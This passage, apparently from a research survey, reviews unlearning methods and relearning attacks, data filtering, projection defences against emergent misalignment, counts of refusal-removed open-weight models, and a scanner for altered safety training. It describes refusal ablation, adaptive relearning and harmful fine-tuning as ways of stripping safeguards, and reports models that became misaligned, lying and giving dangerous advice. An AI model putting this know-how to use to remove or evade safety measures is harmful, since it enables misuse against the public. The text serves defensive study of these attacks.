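| MLP Breaking, CIR and MCU | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% |
| MLP Breaking, CIR and SAM | 65.3% | 26.2% | 28.5% |

Relearning restored nearly all the knowledge that RMU had suppressed. It restored far less after unlearning with MLP Breaking, CIR and MCU combined, which also barely reduced general knowledge. Most of the improvement came from CIR. Adding only MCU to RMU hardly helped, and on these questions CIR worked better with SAM than with MCU.

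The combination with MCU did better than the one with SAM on the biology questions (26.4% against 31.4%) and on historical dates (30.9% against 36.9%). Such small differences don't mean much. A fifth of the 203 cybersecurity questions is about 41, so three percentage points is little more than one question. Results on two other models also favoured adding MCU. With MCU, relearning raised Gemma 2 9B's cybersecurity score only from 22.4% to 24.3%, but it raised Qwen3-8B's from 29.0% to 36.4%.

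In a better test of the theory, Xiao and colleagues changed only which directions MCU removed. The cybersecurity score after relearning was 31.6% when they removed the 32 highest-variance directions, 36.9% when they removed the next 32, and 37.6% when they removed 32 random ones. Avoiding the highest-variance directions therefore seems to matter beyond the effect of training on fewer directions.

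*RepSelect* reports broader tests, on three models and five datasets. Sondej and colleagues stopped each method once it had changed the model's predictions on ordinary text by a small fixed amount. After relearning, RepSelect had lowered the probability of the unwanted answers 4 to 40 times as much as the best of five standard methods, and MMLU accuracy stayed within 1 to 2% of the original model's. These ratios are large partly because some of the standard methods barely unlearned anything within this strict limit. The five standard methods include RMU but not CIR or MCU, so the comparison doesn't show which of the new methods is best. In Sondej and Yang's earlier tests, the accuracy reduction that remained after relearning was 30 to 80 times as large with CIR as with the best rival method, even though they allowed the rivals to raise the model's loss on ordinary text 30 times as much.

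RepSelect was much less effective against tendencies than against knowledge. For answers that encourage animal abuse, the probability per token after relearning was only 13% lower than without unlearning. Sondej and colleagues point out that the reductions multiply, so a 50-token answer would be about a thousand times less likely. But that applies to one exact wording, and the model could give a harmful answer in other words. Sondej and Yang had warned that the basic assumption, that common directions are irrelevant to the target, suits rare facts better than tendencies such as deceptiveness, which may appear throughout the training texts.

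The attacks were also small. Xiao and colleagues retrained for 100 passes over 80% of the facts from 203 cybersecurity or 144 biology questions, with three short sentences per question. For cybersecurity, that is about 490 sentences, or roughly a million tokens over the 100 passes if a sentence averages 20 to 25 tokens. In their hazardous-knowledge tests, Sondej and colleagues used only ten passes over 282 to 447 sentences. They also tuned each defence against the same attack they later used to score it, which favours the defender.

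More passes over the same sentences might not help the attacker much. Xiao and colleagues reported each attack's highest smoothed score, and some attacks had continued past that peak. An attacker with a large and varied collection of texts is more worrying. Those texts could supply a consistent training signal along directions that a few hundred sentences barely affect, and could also contain the missing facts.

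Both groups tested attackers who knew how the defence worked. Sondej and colleagues' attacker concentrated on the low-variance directions that RepSelect changes, but recovered less than ordinary fine-tuning did, as the variance formula predicts, because training is slow along those directions. Xiao and colleagues' attacker trained the defended model to reproduce the original model's activations. This raised the cybersecurity score only from 25.8% to 28.7% with MCU, but from 19.1% to 35.8% with CIR alone. Xiao and colleagues call this attack a stronger threat, but it worked less well against MCU than ordinary relearning did.

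Some of the apparent recovery on multiple-choice tests may be better guessing, which would make the defences look weaker than they are. Sondej and Yang found that, on the cybersecurity questions where relearning raised accuracy, the correct answer was the longest option 52% of the time, compared with 14% for the other questions. Other limitations of these experiments make the defences look stronger than they are. Unlearning France's capital in English weakened the same fact 54% as strongly in German but only 4% as strongly in Portuguese, so knowledge may survive in languages the developer didn't use for unlearning. Removing real weapons knowledge would also require unlearning far more facts than these experiments did.

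### Leaving the material out of training

A model trained on filtered data never learns the hazardous knowledge, so there is no question of whether that knowledge is only hidden. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without texts related to biological threats. The stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list based on hazardous biology papers, which was 8.4% of the main training documents. A looser version used a classifier in the last phase of training to keep flagged documents that it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

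The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but they scored at chance on biology questions when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. O'Brien and colleagues avoided ordinary WMDP scores because a model can get 46% of the biology questions right just by picking the longest answer.

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the filtered topics, for up to 10,000 training steps, which took about 17 hours on two powerful graphics processors. The filtered models resisted relearning better than models protected by circuit breakers, with or without latent adversarial training. They report that a few hundred steps or fewer had been enough to undo earlier defences added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text also quickly undid the circuit breakers, but it didn't raise the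 filtered models' scores on hazardous biology.

This attack used a few hundred times as many tokens as Xiao and colleagues' attack. It was also a different kind of test, because the model had to learn from a large body of relevant papers that the attacker supplied. Relearning tests usually lack a baseline model that never had the knowledge, and filtered models could serve as one. *RepSelect* and the papers on CIR and MCU don't compare their results with filtered models, so they can't show how close their methods come to filtering.

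Filtering doesn't stop a model from using a fact that someone puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models a passage containing each answer. The filtered models did well. Adding circuit breakers stopped them from using the passages, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages. O'Brien and colleagues note that if a search tool can find the right passage, a person could use the tool directly, so the model may add little. That argument is weaker for a model that can combine many passages into a working plan, an ability that multiple-choice questions don't test.

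Also training the filtered models on false biology texts didn't help, and often raised their scores on the hazardous questions. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the texts made the models more familiar with the subject and better at guessing.

It is also unclear how well filtering works for larger models, which may work out missing facts from what they know. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) add in the *International AI Safety Report* that developers can't easily find every harmful text in a huge dataset. Filtering seems to prevent complex abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, better than simple ones, such as writing offensive text. It also conflicts with usefulness for some topics. For example, much of what a model needs to attack software is ordinary programming skill, which developers want to keep.

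The Chinese company Moonshot faced this conflict with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading open-weight model it announced in October 2026. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company deliberately reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. It did so by cutting hacking data before releasing the weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) notes that nobody outside the company could check its reported test results before it released the weights.

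Moonshot's approach also seems to differ from the filtering that O'Brien and colleagues tested. Maier says the model uses the same base as its predecessor, Kimi K3, and differs mainly in its later training. If so, removing hacking data from that later stage leaves whatever the base model learned about hacking in pretraining, and fine-tuning might restore some of the lost ability.

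## Fine-tuning experiments that block an unwanted trait

Fine-tuning can give a model a bad trait that its developer never meant to teach. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes the original demonstration, in which Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code when asked for help with Python. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappeared when the team presented the same code as material for a security course, so the apparent intent behind the examples matters as well as their content. The measured rate varied widely with the questions, from 20% on eight selected questions to 6% on a set of 48 fixed in advance.

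According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the reason for this broad effect is still contested. One explanation is that the model already represents a malicious or reckless persona, and adopting it is an easy way to fit the bad examples. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found some support for this in Qwen2.5-32B. Moving activations along a misaligned-persona direction lowered the loss on insecure code faster than the loss on secure code, while a random direction had almost no effect. If this explanation is right, making the persona unavailable during training would force the model to learn the narrow task some other way.

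### Removing directions while the model learns

Casademunt and colleagues (2025) called this idea concept ablation fine-tuning. The developer first finds directions that represent the unwanted trait. On every forward pass during training, each activation h at the chosen layers becomes

h − QQᵀh,

where the columns of Q are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span those directions. The later layers then receive nothing along them. The projection also removes them from the gradient that flows back to earlier layers, so a weight change can't lower the loss just by moving activations along the trait. After training, the developer takes the projection out.

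This is the same kind of orthogonal projection as refusal ablation. It doesn't guarantee linear guardedness, because Q need not contain the difference between two class means. The test is how the model behaves after the projection is removed.

According to Drake and Eberstadt, Casademunt and colleagues' method reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter coding model and about sixfold in a 24-billion-parameter general model. Drake and Eberstadt's own version projected out a single persona direction while training Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. After training, 2.0% of the model's coherent prose answers were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when a random direction was projected out. The model still wrote insecure code about as often (8.0% against 10.4%), so it kept most of the narrow skill.

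### The persona-subspace study

Casademunt and colleagues found their directions by comparing a model before and after it became misaligned. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (July 2026), Nadaf found directions without using a misaligned model. Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same answers twice, first with an instruction describing their writer as reckless and then with one describing the writer as cautious. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected the description of the writer. Nadaf did this for medicine, finance, sport and code, and reduced each set of differences to a four-dimensional subspace. The four subspaces had an average overlap of 0.51, where 1 means identical and random subspaces would score about 0.0008.

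Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice and tested it on unrelated questions. The table gives the share of answers that a judge model rated both coherent and misaligned.

| What Nadaf projected out | With projection | Without projection |
|---|---|---|
| Persona subspace, from activations during training | 0.0% | 27.7% |
| The same, minus its overlap with the assistant direction | 0.0% | 27.7% |
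| Random subspace of equal rank, from activations during training | 27.5% | 27.7% |
| Persona subspace, from the weight gradient during training | 26.6% | 26.7% |
| Persona subspace, from activations after training | 17.7% | 27.9% |

The second row controls for general damage. The persona subspace overlapped with the direction that represents the model's default assistant character (average cosine 0.565), so removing it might have disrupted general assistant behaviour. Removing only the part perpendicular to the assistant direction worked just as well. The judge gave that model's answers an average alignment score of 92.4 out of 100, compared with 34.0 for the model trained without protection.

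The random control is weaker than it looks because a random four-dimensional subspace contains on average less than 0.1% of the squared length of a 5,120-dimensional activation, while the persona subspace contains much more. Removing another heavily used subspace might also have prevented misalignment, but Nadaf didn't test this.

A bigger problem is that the model also stopped giving the financial advice it was trained to give. Its score on that narrow task fell from 90.2% to zero, although Nadaf had set the maximum acceptable drop at five points in advance. The score is hard to interpret because it comes from the same alignment ratings as the main result, so anything that makes answers more responsible also lowers it. Still, the experiment can't show whether the method blocked a misaligned trait, the ability to portray a bad character, or most of what the training data taught. A developer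 could achieve the last of these by not training on the data. In this respect, Drake and Eberstadt's smaller reduction is better evidence that a projection can separate the trait from the task.

### Why the place of the projection matters

Projecting the persona subspace out of the activations removes the persona component wherever it comes from, but projecting it out of the weight gradient still lets that component grow through changes in earlier layers. Suppose a layer multiplies its input z by a matrix W and adds the result to the residual stream. The filtered gradient can't change how W maps z to the persona direction, but W may already write along that direction. If W originally writes 2z₁ there, and permitted changes in earlier layers raise z₁ from 0 to 3, the persona component rises from 0 to 6 without any forbidden change to W.

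This fits Nadaf's results, though the two experiments differed in more than where they applied the projection. The experiment that projected activations trained seven types of weight matrix per layer, while the one that projected gradients trained only two. When Nadaf instead kept only the part of the gradient inside the subspace, 11.5% of answers were misaligned, so updates confined to the subspace can produce some of the trait.

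When the subspace is removed also matters. Projecting it out of an already misaligned model removed only about a third of the misalignment, whereas refusal ablation usually works on finished models. Nadaf also edited the subspace out of a finished model's weights. When he looked for it again in the edited model, about 97% of what he found lay within the subspace he had removed.

Adding or subtracting a trait vector during training leads the weights to compensate, but projecting the trait direction out does not. Suppose activations start at position 0 along the trait direction, and the training data are easiest to fit at position 2. If the developer adds 3 throughout training, the weights need to contribute only −1, and the model stays at −1 when the developer stops. If the developer subtracts 3, the weights need to contribute 5, and the finished model has more of the trait than ordinary training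 would have given it. Projection keeps the position at 0 whatever the weights contribute, so changing their contribution does not improve the fit.

Drake and Eberstadt found that subtracting a persona direction during training on bad medical advice raised misalignment from about 24% to 50% in a 7-billion-parameter model and from 19% to 28% in a 32-billion-parameter one. They conclude that removing the direction is not a general remedy and can backfire when the training data are openly harmful. But they tested subtraction, whereas Nadaf used projection on financial advice that was also openly harmful, and it didn't backfire. Projection might still fail in Drake and Eberstadt's setting, since they updated all the weights and Nadaf trained only an adapter.

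Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed adding the vector during training, which they called preventative steering. This generally helps, but it can change other behaviour. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) added a hallucination vector while training Qwen2.5-7B on data that encourage made-up answers. At the highest strength, the success rate of harmful requests fell from 72.3% to 4.4%, but the hallucination score was still 77.3%. With a sycophancy vector on Llama-3.1-8B, harmful requests on the same benchmark succeeded slightly more often (11.9% against 8.2%). General knowledge and coherence barely changed in either case, so checking only those would have missed both effects.

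### BLOCK-EM and the return of misalignment

A softer approach penalises the trait's features instead of deleting them. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, used a sparse autoencoder to compare Llama-3.1-8B with a version that bad financial advice had made misaligned. They kept 20 features that passed a causal test, which required that strengthening the feature's misaligned tendency made the original model misbehave and that reversing it repaired the misaligned one. During fine-tuning, they added a penalty for each feature that normally rises with misalignment:

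λ · max(0, z − z₀)²,

where z is the feature's activation in the model being trained, z₀ is its activation in the original model, and λ sets the strength. Features that normally fall have the mirror-image penalty. Nothing happens unless training pushes a feature in the misaligned direction.

After one pass through the financial data, 40% of the ordinarily fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned. The strongest penalty reduced this to 2.8% but made 12% of answers incoherent. Freezing the layers after the penalised one avoided most of that damage while reducing misalignment to about 3%. Penalising the same 20 features also reduced misalignment when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained on other kinds of bad advice and on vulnerable code. Misalignment fell by up to 95% across six domains. At a setting that reduced it by 93% on average, performance on the narrow task fell by only about 4%. Penalising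 20 random features had no effect.

This is the clearest evidence that a developer can block the broad trait and keep the narrow behaviour, but the effect wore off with more training. After two passes at one penalty strength, about 32% of answers were misaligned again. The penalty itself stayed near zero throughout, so the 20 features hadn't come back. Ustaomeroglu and Qu looked for the new route:

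- Freezing all layers after the penalised one didn't stop the return, so the later layers weren't needed for it.
- Replacing the activations at the penalised layer with the original model's, for each generated token, eliminated misalignment. The signal was therefore already present at that layer.
- A new search found other features at the same layer that could influence misalignment, though on average only about 60% as strongly as the first set.

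Penalising all 100 old and new features together kept misalignment lower but didn't prevent its return. Other directions evidently produced the same effect as the blocked ones, much as a new classifier finds another usable direction after each round of iterative erasure.

Nadaf's projection still worked after a second training pass, with 0.024% of answers misaligned compared with 25.3% for unprotected training. A hard projection may be more durable than a penalty, but two passes is a short test, and the models and training data were different. Nadaf's model had also lost the narrow task, whereas the model in BLOCK-EM kept learning to give bad advice, so training continued to favour any change that made such advice easier to produce. Until someone tests a projection that preserves the task over many passes, a developer should assume that blocking a fixed set of directions will eventually stop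 working. Monitoring those directions won't reveal when, since activity along them stayed low in BLOCK-EM. The developer would have to test the model's behaviour throughout training and search for new directions as the model changes.

Those behavioural tests can mislead. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that measured rates change substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or threshold. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that differences in answer length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once. *Conditional misalignment* reports that after some common remedies, such as further training on harmless data, models behave well on ordinary questions but misbehave when a question contains cues from the bad training data. Tests of whether a trait has been blocked should therefore include such cues.

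### Who runs the training

All these methods rely on a cooperative setting, in which the defender chooses the training procedure and keeps the projection or penalty in place, and nobody is trying to restore the trait. Training still pushes against the block, as BLOCK-EM shows, but only as far as this helps fit the data.

A fine-tuning service is a partly cooperative case, because the company runs the training but the customer supplies the data. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) compares defences for such services. On Qwen2.5-7B, preventative steering with an "evil" vector reduced emergent misalignment by 96.6% on average. Mixing in 5% of carefully selected harmless examples reduced it by 94.3% and didn't require finding a direction. In a reinforcement learning test with steering, a small model's maths accuracy fell from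 66% to 38% instead of rising to 91%. The mixed-in examples caused no such harm, so editing activations isn't obviously the best choice even for a cooperative developer.

These defences don't stop a customer who wants the narrow harmful behaviour. Kaczér and colleagues consider it an advantage for a defence to leave that behaviour intact, because legitimate customers may need unusual training data. With the selected examples mixed in, the model trained on bad medical advice still gave misaligned answers to about 52% of medical questions, the same as without a defence. A customer who can also choose how long to train might keep training until the broad trait returns.

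The defence doesn't work against someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model. The attacker can leave out the projection or set the penalty to zero, and nothing in a model trained with either one would restore it. The trait's directions also remain in the model. Nadaf found the persona subspace in a model that nobody had made misaligned, and adding it to that model's activations made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned without any training. Blocking the subspace during one training run keeps that run from strengthening the trait, but it doesn't limit the next one. Kaczér and colleagues cite an example from a related defence that penalises changes in the model's predictions, where emergent misalignment reappeared after minimal further training without the penalty.

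## Surveys of released models and who benefits from these tools

Someone who wants an open-weight model that doesn't refuse requests rarely has to modify one themselves, because other people have already uploaded thousands of altered models. Three surveys have counted these models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. The surveys provide fairly good evidence about how people remove refusals and how the altered models spread, but much weaker evidence about harm.

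### Three ways of counting

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched model names, tags and descriptions for terms such as "uncensored". Filtering out models that don't generate text left 8,608 repositories, most of which hold one model each. The search terms included "roleplay", so the total probably includes some models that were never modified to remove refusals.

Keywords also miss models with uninformative descriptions. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, therefore built a graph linking models to the models and datasets they came from. They labelled 1,218 models as lacking safeguards and another 1,218 as having them, then trained a neural network to classify the rest. If someone fine-tuned a model on a dataset known to be toxic, for example, the network can classify the model as lacking safeguards even if its description doesn't mention this.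 On the labelled models, the network was right 98.9% of the time, compared with 74.2% for keyword matching. It identified 11,598 models without safeguards among 17,104 candidates.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 17,727 candidates through a keyword search in several languages and sorted them with a language model. The language model classified 3,471 as original altered models and 8,164 as compressed copies, which store the weights less precisely so that a model can run on an ordinary computer. Nobody checked these classifications against human judgement.

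| Survey | Data up to | Models counted | Compressed copies among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | 11,598 | 8,647 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 | about half |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 12,182 | 8,164 |

The figures people usually quote from these surveys differ mainly because some include copies. The 3,471 models in the 10a Labs study are only the originals. Adding copies and 547 merged models brings its total close to that of Lin and colleagues, who found only about 2,950 models that weren't compressed copies. The agreement is partly a coincidence, since the 10a Labs data cover eight more months and Lin and colleagues counted any model without adequate safeguards, a broader definition that includes base models such as Mistral-7B-v0.1 that never had any.

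The compliance figures come from small samples because testing thousands of models would take too long. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. The modified models complied with 80.0% on average and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. Some sources quote 74.1%, which comes from the September 2025 preprint. Neither figure describes all 8,608 models. The 20 models weren't chosen at random, and the selection favoured large and recent ones. Some of the requests tested whether models followed Chinese rules on political content, so some answers counted as unsafe wouldn't be considered harmful elsewhere.

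Lin and colleagues got a similar result with 55 harmful requests. The 84 models they sampled from those without safeguards answered 69.3% of them without a refusal phrase, while 22 models with safeguards answered 23.1% that way. Only 16.5% of the 11,598 models carried Hugging Face's label for content unsuitable for some audiences, and the label doesn't stop anyone from downloading a model.

### Projection and fine-tuning

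Until mid-2025, people removed refusals mostly by fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues attribute 1,620 models to training or fine-tuning, 744 to merging and 548 to refusal ablation. Nearly all the rest were compressed copies.

That changed in November 2025, after a programmer released a tool that automates refusal ablation. According to 10a Labs, the tool produced 55.5% of the new originals that month and 54% in the first quarter of 2026. In May 2026, NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported over 6,000 ablated models on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024. It also cited research by NCITE, a counterterrorism consortium supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, that found ablated models now outnumber those altered in other ways.

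The 10a Labs figures imply that projection accounts for at least about 40% of all originals since January 2024. In the four and a half months after the tool's release, people uploaded about 338 originals a month, or roughly 1,500 in total. If they used the tool to make 55% of these, that is about 830 models, or 24% of the 3,471 originals. Another 17% show signs of refusal ablation but have no named tool. The true share could be much higher, because there is no indication of how 21% of originals were altered.

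Lin and colleagues compared 12 fine-tuned models and 12 ablated models with the models they came from. Fine-tuning raised the share of harmful requests answered without a refusal phrase from 20.6% to 77.6%, and ablation raised it from 12.5% to 68.0%. With so few models, the difference between the methods could be due to chance.

### Copies, downloads and harm

The people who make altered models and the people who copy them are mostly different groups. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts that produced originals, and 61% of those accounts had published only one. Copying is far more concentrated, with three accounts making 52% of the compressed copies. Other people made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 originals.

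Deleting an original therefore doesn't remove the model from circulation. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the models they identified had also spread to five other hosting platforms. Copying is concentrated in a few accounts, so hosting sites could affect many copies by acting against those accounts. Hugging Face no longer hosts the second-largest of these accounts or its models. 10a Labs says that copies of the account's 936 uploads persist elsewhere, but doesn't measure how many. Others could also take over the work, because much of it is automated.

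Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use these models. Hugging Face doesn't publish downloads per user, and one person who runs a model on several rented computers may download it to each one. The count also misses people who get copies from other sites. Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads for the whole collection, slightly more than the 38.4 million for one popular unmodified model.

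Lin and colleagues use a broader definition, which inflates the download count far more. Their average of 15,461 downloads per model implies about 179 million in total. Five base models that never had refusal training, including Mistral-7B-v0.1 and several from the early GPT-Neo family, account for about 50 million of these, so those downloads can't be evidence of demand for models with refusals removed.

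Applications are closer to actual use, but the surveys differ on how many are malicious. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend altered models. Its language model classified 25% as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. For Lin and colleagues, two security professionals reviewed 229 such applications and judged only 14, or 6%, to be designed for malicious services. The 10a Labs survey is later and covers more software, but it also includes hacking tools, some of which may serve legitimate security testing.

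There is some direct evidence of misuse. Lin and colleagues identified 52 commercial web services running on models without safeguards, of which 37 offered sexual role-play and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. NPR describes a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used such a model to research an attack. But people usually run altered models on their own computers, where no developer can see the conversations. No survey has measured how much harm these models cause or how much of it would have happened without them.

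### The case that attackers gain most

The argument that erasure tools mainly help attackers has five premises: refusal ablation takes little compute, needs no training, persists when the modified model is redistributed, and works on many models, and defences lag behind.

There is strong evidence that small models are cheap to alter. NPR reports that the automated tool can finish in a few minutes, and the head of an AI security company told NPR that work once reserved for senior data scientists now needs only a laptop costing about $400. The number of producers known to 10a Labs grew from about 640 to over 1,055 after the tool's release. But 41% of the altered models in its survey have 3 to 8 billion parameters, and altering and running the largest open-weight models still takes expensive hardware.

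Ablation needs no training, so an attacker doesn't have to collect harmful answers. It also avoids defences, such as SEAM, that react only to harmful fine-tuning. Its effect persists after the model is compressed. In tests by Lin and colleagues, compressed copies answered 68.1% of harmful requests without a refusal phrase, compared with 71.9% for the uncompressed models.

The attack also works on models from many developers. In the 10a Labs survey, 57% of the altered models came from Western base models and 38% from Chinese ones. One account used the automated tool on 72 base-model families in 79 days. But an upload doesn't prove that the edit worked well, and ablation has been less reliable on reasoning models.

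Casper and colleagues describe a large gap between what the inventors of defences claim and what outside tests find. Papers that propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but when other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best withstand only a few hundred training steps. Newer defences against refusal ablation do better in their inventors' tests, but have had little outside scrutiny.

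The argument's premises are mostly true, but they concern refusal ablation, which needs only the difference between two averages and not the guarantee that LEACE provides. They justify worrying about easy tools for removing refusals, but they are weak evidence that research on guaranteed erasure has helped attackers much.

### Replies to the argument

Ablation largely adds only convenience, because attackers could remove refusals by fine-tuning anyway. Sokhansanj cites a team that removed most safeguards from a 70-billion-parameter model in 2024 for less than $200, and another that needed only 100 examples and about an hour on a consumer graphics card. Many altered models in use today also rely little on projection. Of the applications that 10a Labs found, 30% use a family of models trained mainly on data without refusals.

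Convenience still seems to affect how many models people produce. People uploaded about 89 originals a month before the automated tool was available and 338 a month afterwards, and those who used it were more likely to publish a second model. But the tool doesn't explain the whole increase. If it made 55% of the new models, other methods still produced about 150 a month, well above the earlier rate. New applications had also begun increasing in mid-2025, months before the tool existed, as software for downloading and running models became easier to use. Once a few people have published good altered models, thousands more may offer the average user little that is new.

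Defenders of publication also point out that researchers can train models to withstand a known attack, as ART, ReFAT and INSEP do. This benefit has come slowly, however. INSEP appeared more than two years after Arditi and colleagues described the attack in 2024. Meanwhile, developers released many capable models that no later defence can protect, because anyone can start from the original weights. Casper and colleagues add that each defence involves training against a narrow class of attacks. INSEP, for example, made practically no difference against harmful fine-tuning.

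A third reply is that evaluators who measure dangerous abilities need models without refusals, because refusals would hide those abilities. Ablation suits this purpose because, like the edit that Łucki and colleagues used on an unlearned model, it can't add new knowledge to the model. But ablation can lower accuracy, so evaluators who used it alone might underestimate a model's abilities.

Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release. Evaluators can make their own altered models, so they don't need public ones. Their needs are a better reason to publish the method than to publish thousands of finished models.

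Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed the automated tool, told NPR that a very small group of companies decides what models may discuss, and that keeping unrestricted models for the powerful would entrench their power. The surveys can't settle whether such models should be widely available, because that depends on how much people value access compared with the risk of misuse. But they show that many users have purposes other than crime. NPR's sources mention security research and simulations of terrorist attacks for law enforcement.

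### Detecting altered safety training

Attackers can use differences in activations to find a refusal direction, and defenders might use the same differences to recognise a model whose refusals have been removed. This would help a hosting site that has to check thousands of uploads, or a company that wants to know whether a downloaded model matches its description.

Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, built a scanner that compares a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. It finds the direction between the two averages and computes

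separation = (harmful mean − harmless mean) / pooled standard deviation,

with positions measured along that direction. A separation above 3.5 passes, and one below 2 suggests that the model has no safety training. An optional second check compares the direction with the one in a trusted copy of the original model. It requires a cosine similarity above 0.8 and a change in separation of less than 20%.

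Messenger tested 14 models: seven ordinary chat models, two base models, two with refusal ablated and three fine-tuned to comply. The table gives results for six of them. Compliance is the share of 20 harmful requests that the model answered, measured by a simple search for refusal phrases.

| Model | Separation | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat version | 5.67 | 57% |
| The same, ablated | 3.33 | 93% |
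| The same, fine-tuned to comply | 5.45 | 97% |
| Gemma-2-9B, chat version | 4.66 | 5% |
| The same, ablated | 4.54 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base version | 0.69 | 75% |

Messenger tested the scanner on each of 14 models, using thresholds set on the other 13, and it classified 10 (71%) correctly. Two of the four errors are less serious than they look. In one, the scanner flagged a Mistral chat model that complied with 95% of the harmful requests, so the warning was more accurate than the model's label. In the other, it rated the ablated Llama model worse than its category suggested.

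The other two are real failures. Ablation rotated Gemma's direction but left the separation almost unchanged. Messenger reports that comparison with the original model catches this, but the detection looks fragile in the published figures. At the layer the scanner picks, the similarity was 0.83 and the separation changed by about 15%, both within the limits. The similarity fell as low as 0.70 at other layers, so a user would have to check several. The Llama model fine-tuned to comply passed both checks at every layer tested.

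These failures fit the earlier evidence that harmfulness and refusal are separate. The scanner measures whether a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, which is only indirectly related to how the model responds to them. Across the 14 models, separation correlated with compliance at −0.55, but the rank correlation was weaker and not statistically significant.

Sampling error also limits these results, because Messenger measured each concept with only 16 pairs of requests. Resampling those pairs gave a typical 95% interval 3.4 units wide, more than twice the distance between the two thresholds. In 62% of cases the interval included the passing threshold, so another set of requests could have changed the result.

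A successful defence might also trigger false alarms. INSEP reduces the separation between harmful and harmless activations along the direction the scanner measures, to only about 0.07 in its longer training run. Although nobody has tested this, the scanner would probably flag such a model as having no safety training, even though it refuses more reliably under attack than an ordinary model.

For now, the scanner is best suited to flagging models for further tests. A scan takes 10 to 40 seconds, but Messenger's behavioural test takes only two or three minutes more and measures compliance directly. Casper and colleagues describe a way to infer a model's ancestry from its weights, which could identify the original model to compare against. Neither the scanner nor this method can stop someone from running an altered model at home.

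### Official assessments

The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, describes risk mitigation techniques for open-weight models as immature. One technique it covers is deleting concepts such as "violence" or "abuse" from a model's internal representations. According to the update, this can help against some misuse, but people who know how to fine-tune a model can often reverse it. Unlearning does no better, since several studies reversed it with fewer than 100 examples. The update describes filtering the training data as more robust.

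That assessment predates INSEP and the newest unlearning methods, so it may be too pessimistic about what is possible in the laboratory, but it still describes released models fairly well. The full 2026 report, as NPR summarises it, covers measures outside the model. Hosting sites can restrict models trained for harmful purposes, and developers should assess the potential for harm before release. But the report warns that legitimate uses can be hard to tell from malicious ones once the weights are public.

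In the United States, NCITE (2026) held a workshop in April to show members of Congress what models without refusals can produce, and gave lawmakers another demonstration in September. These demonstrations show that dangerous answers are easy to get, but they don't measure how often people act on them. NPR notes that people download the software from Hugging Face and GitHub, which are legal and open to the public, although one congressman described it after the April event as available on "kind of the black market".
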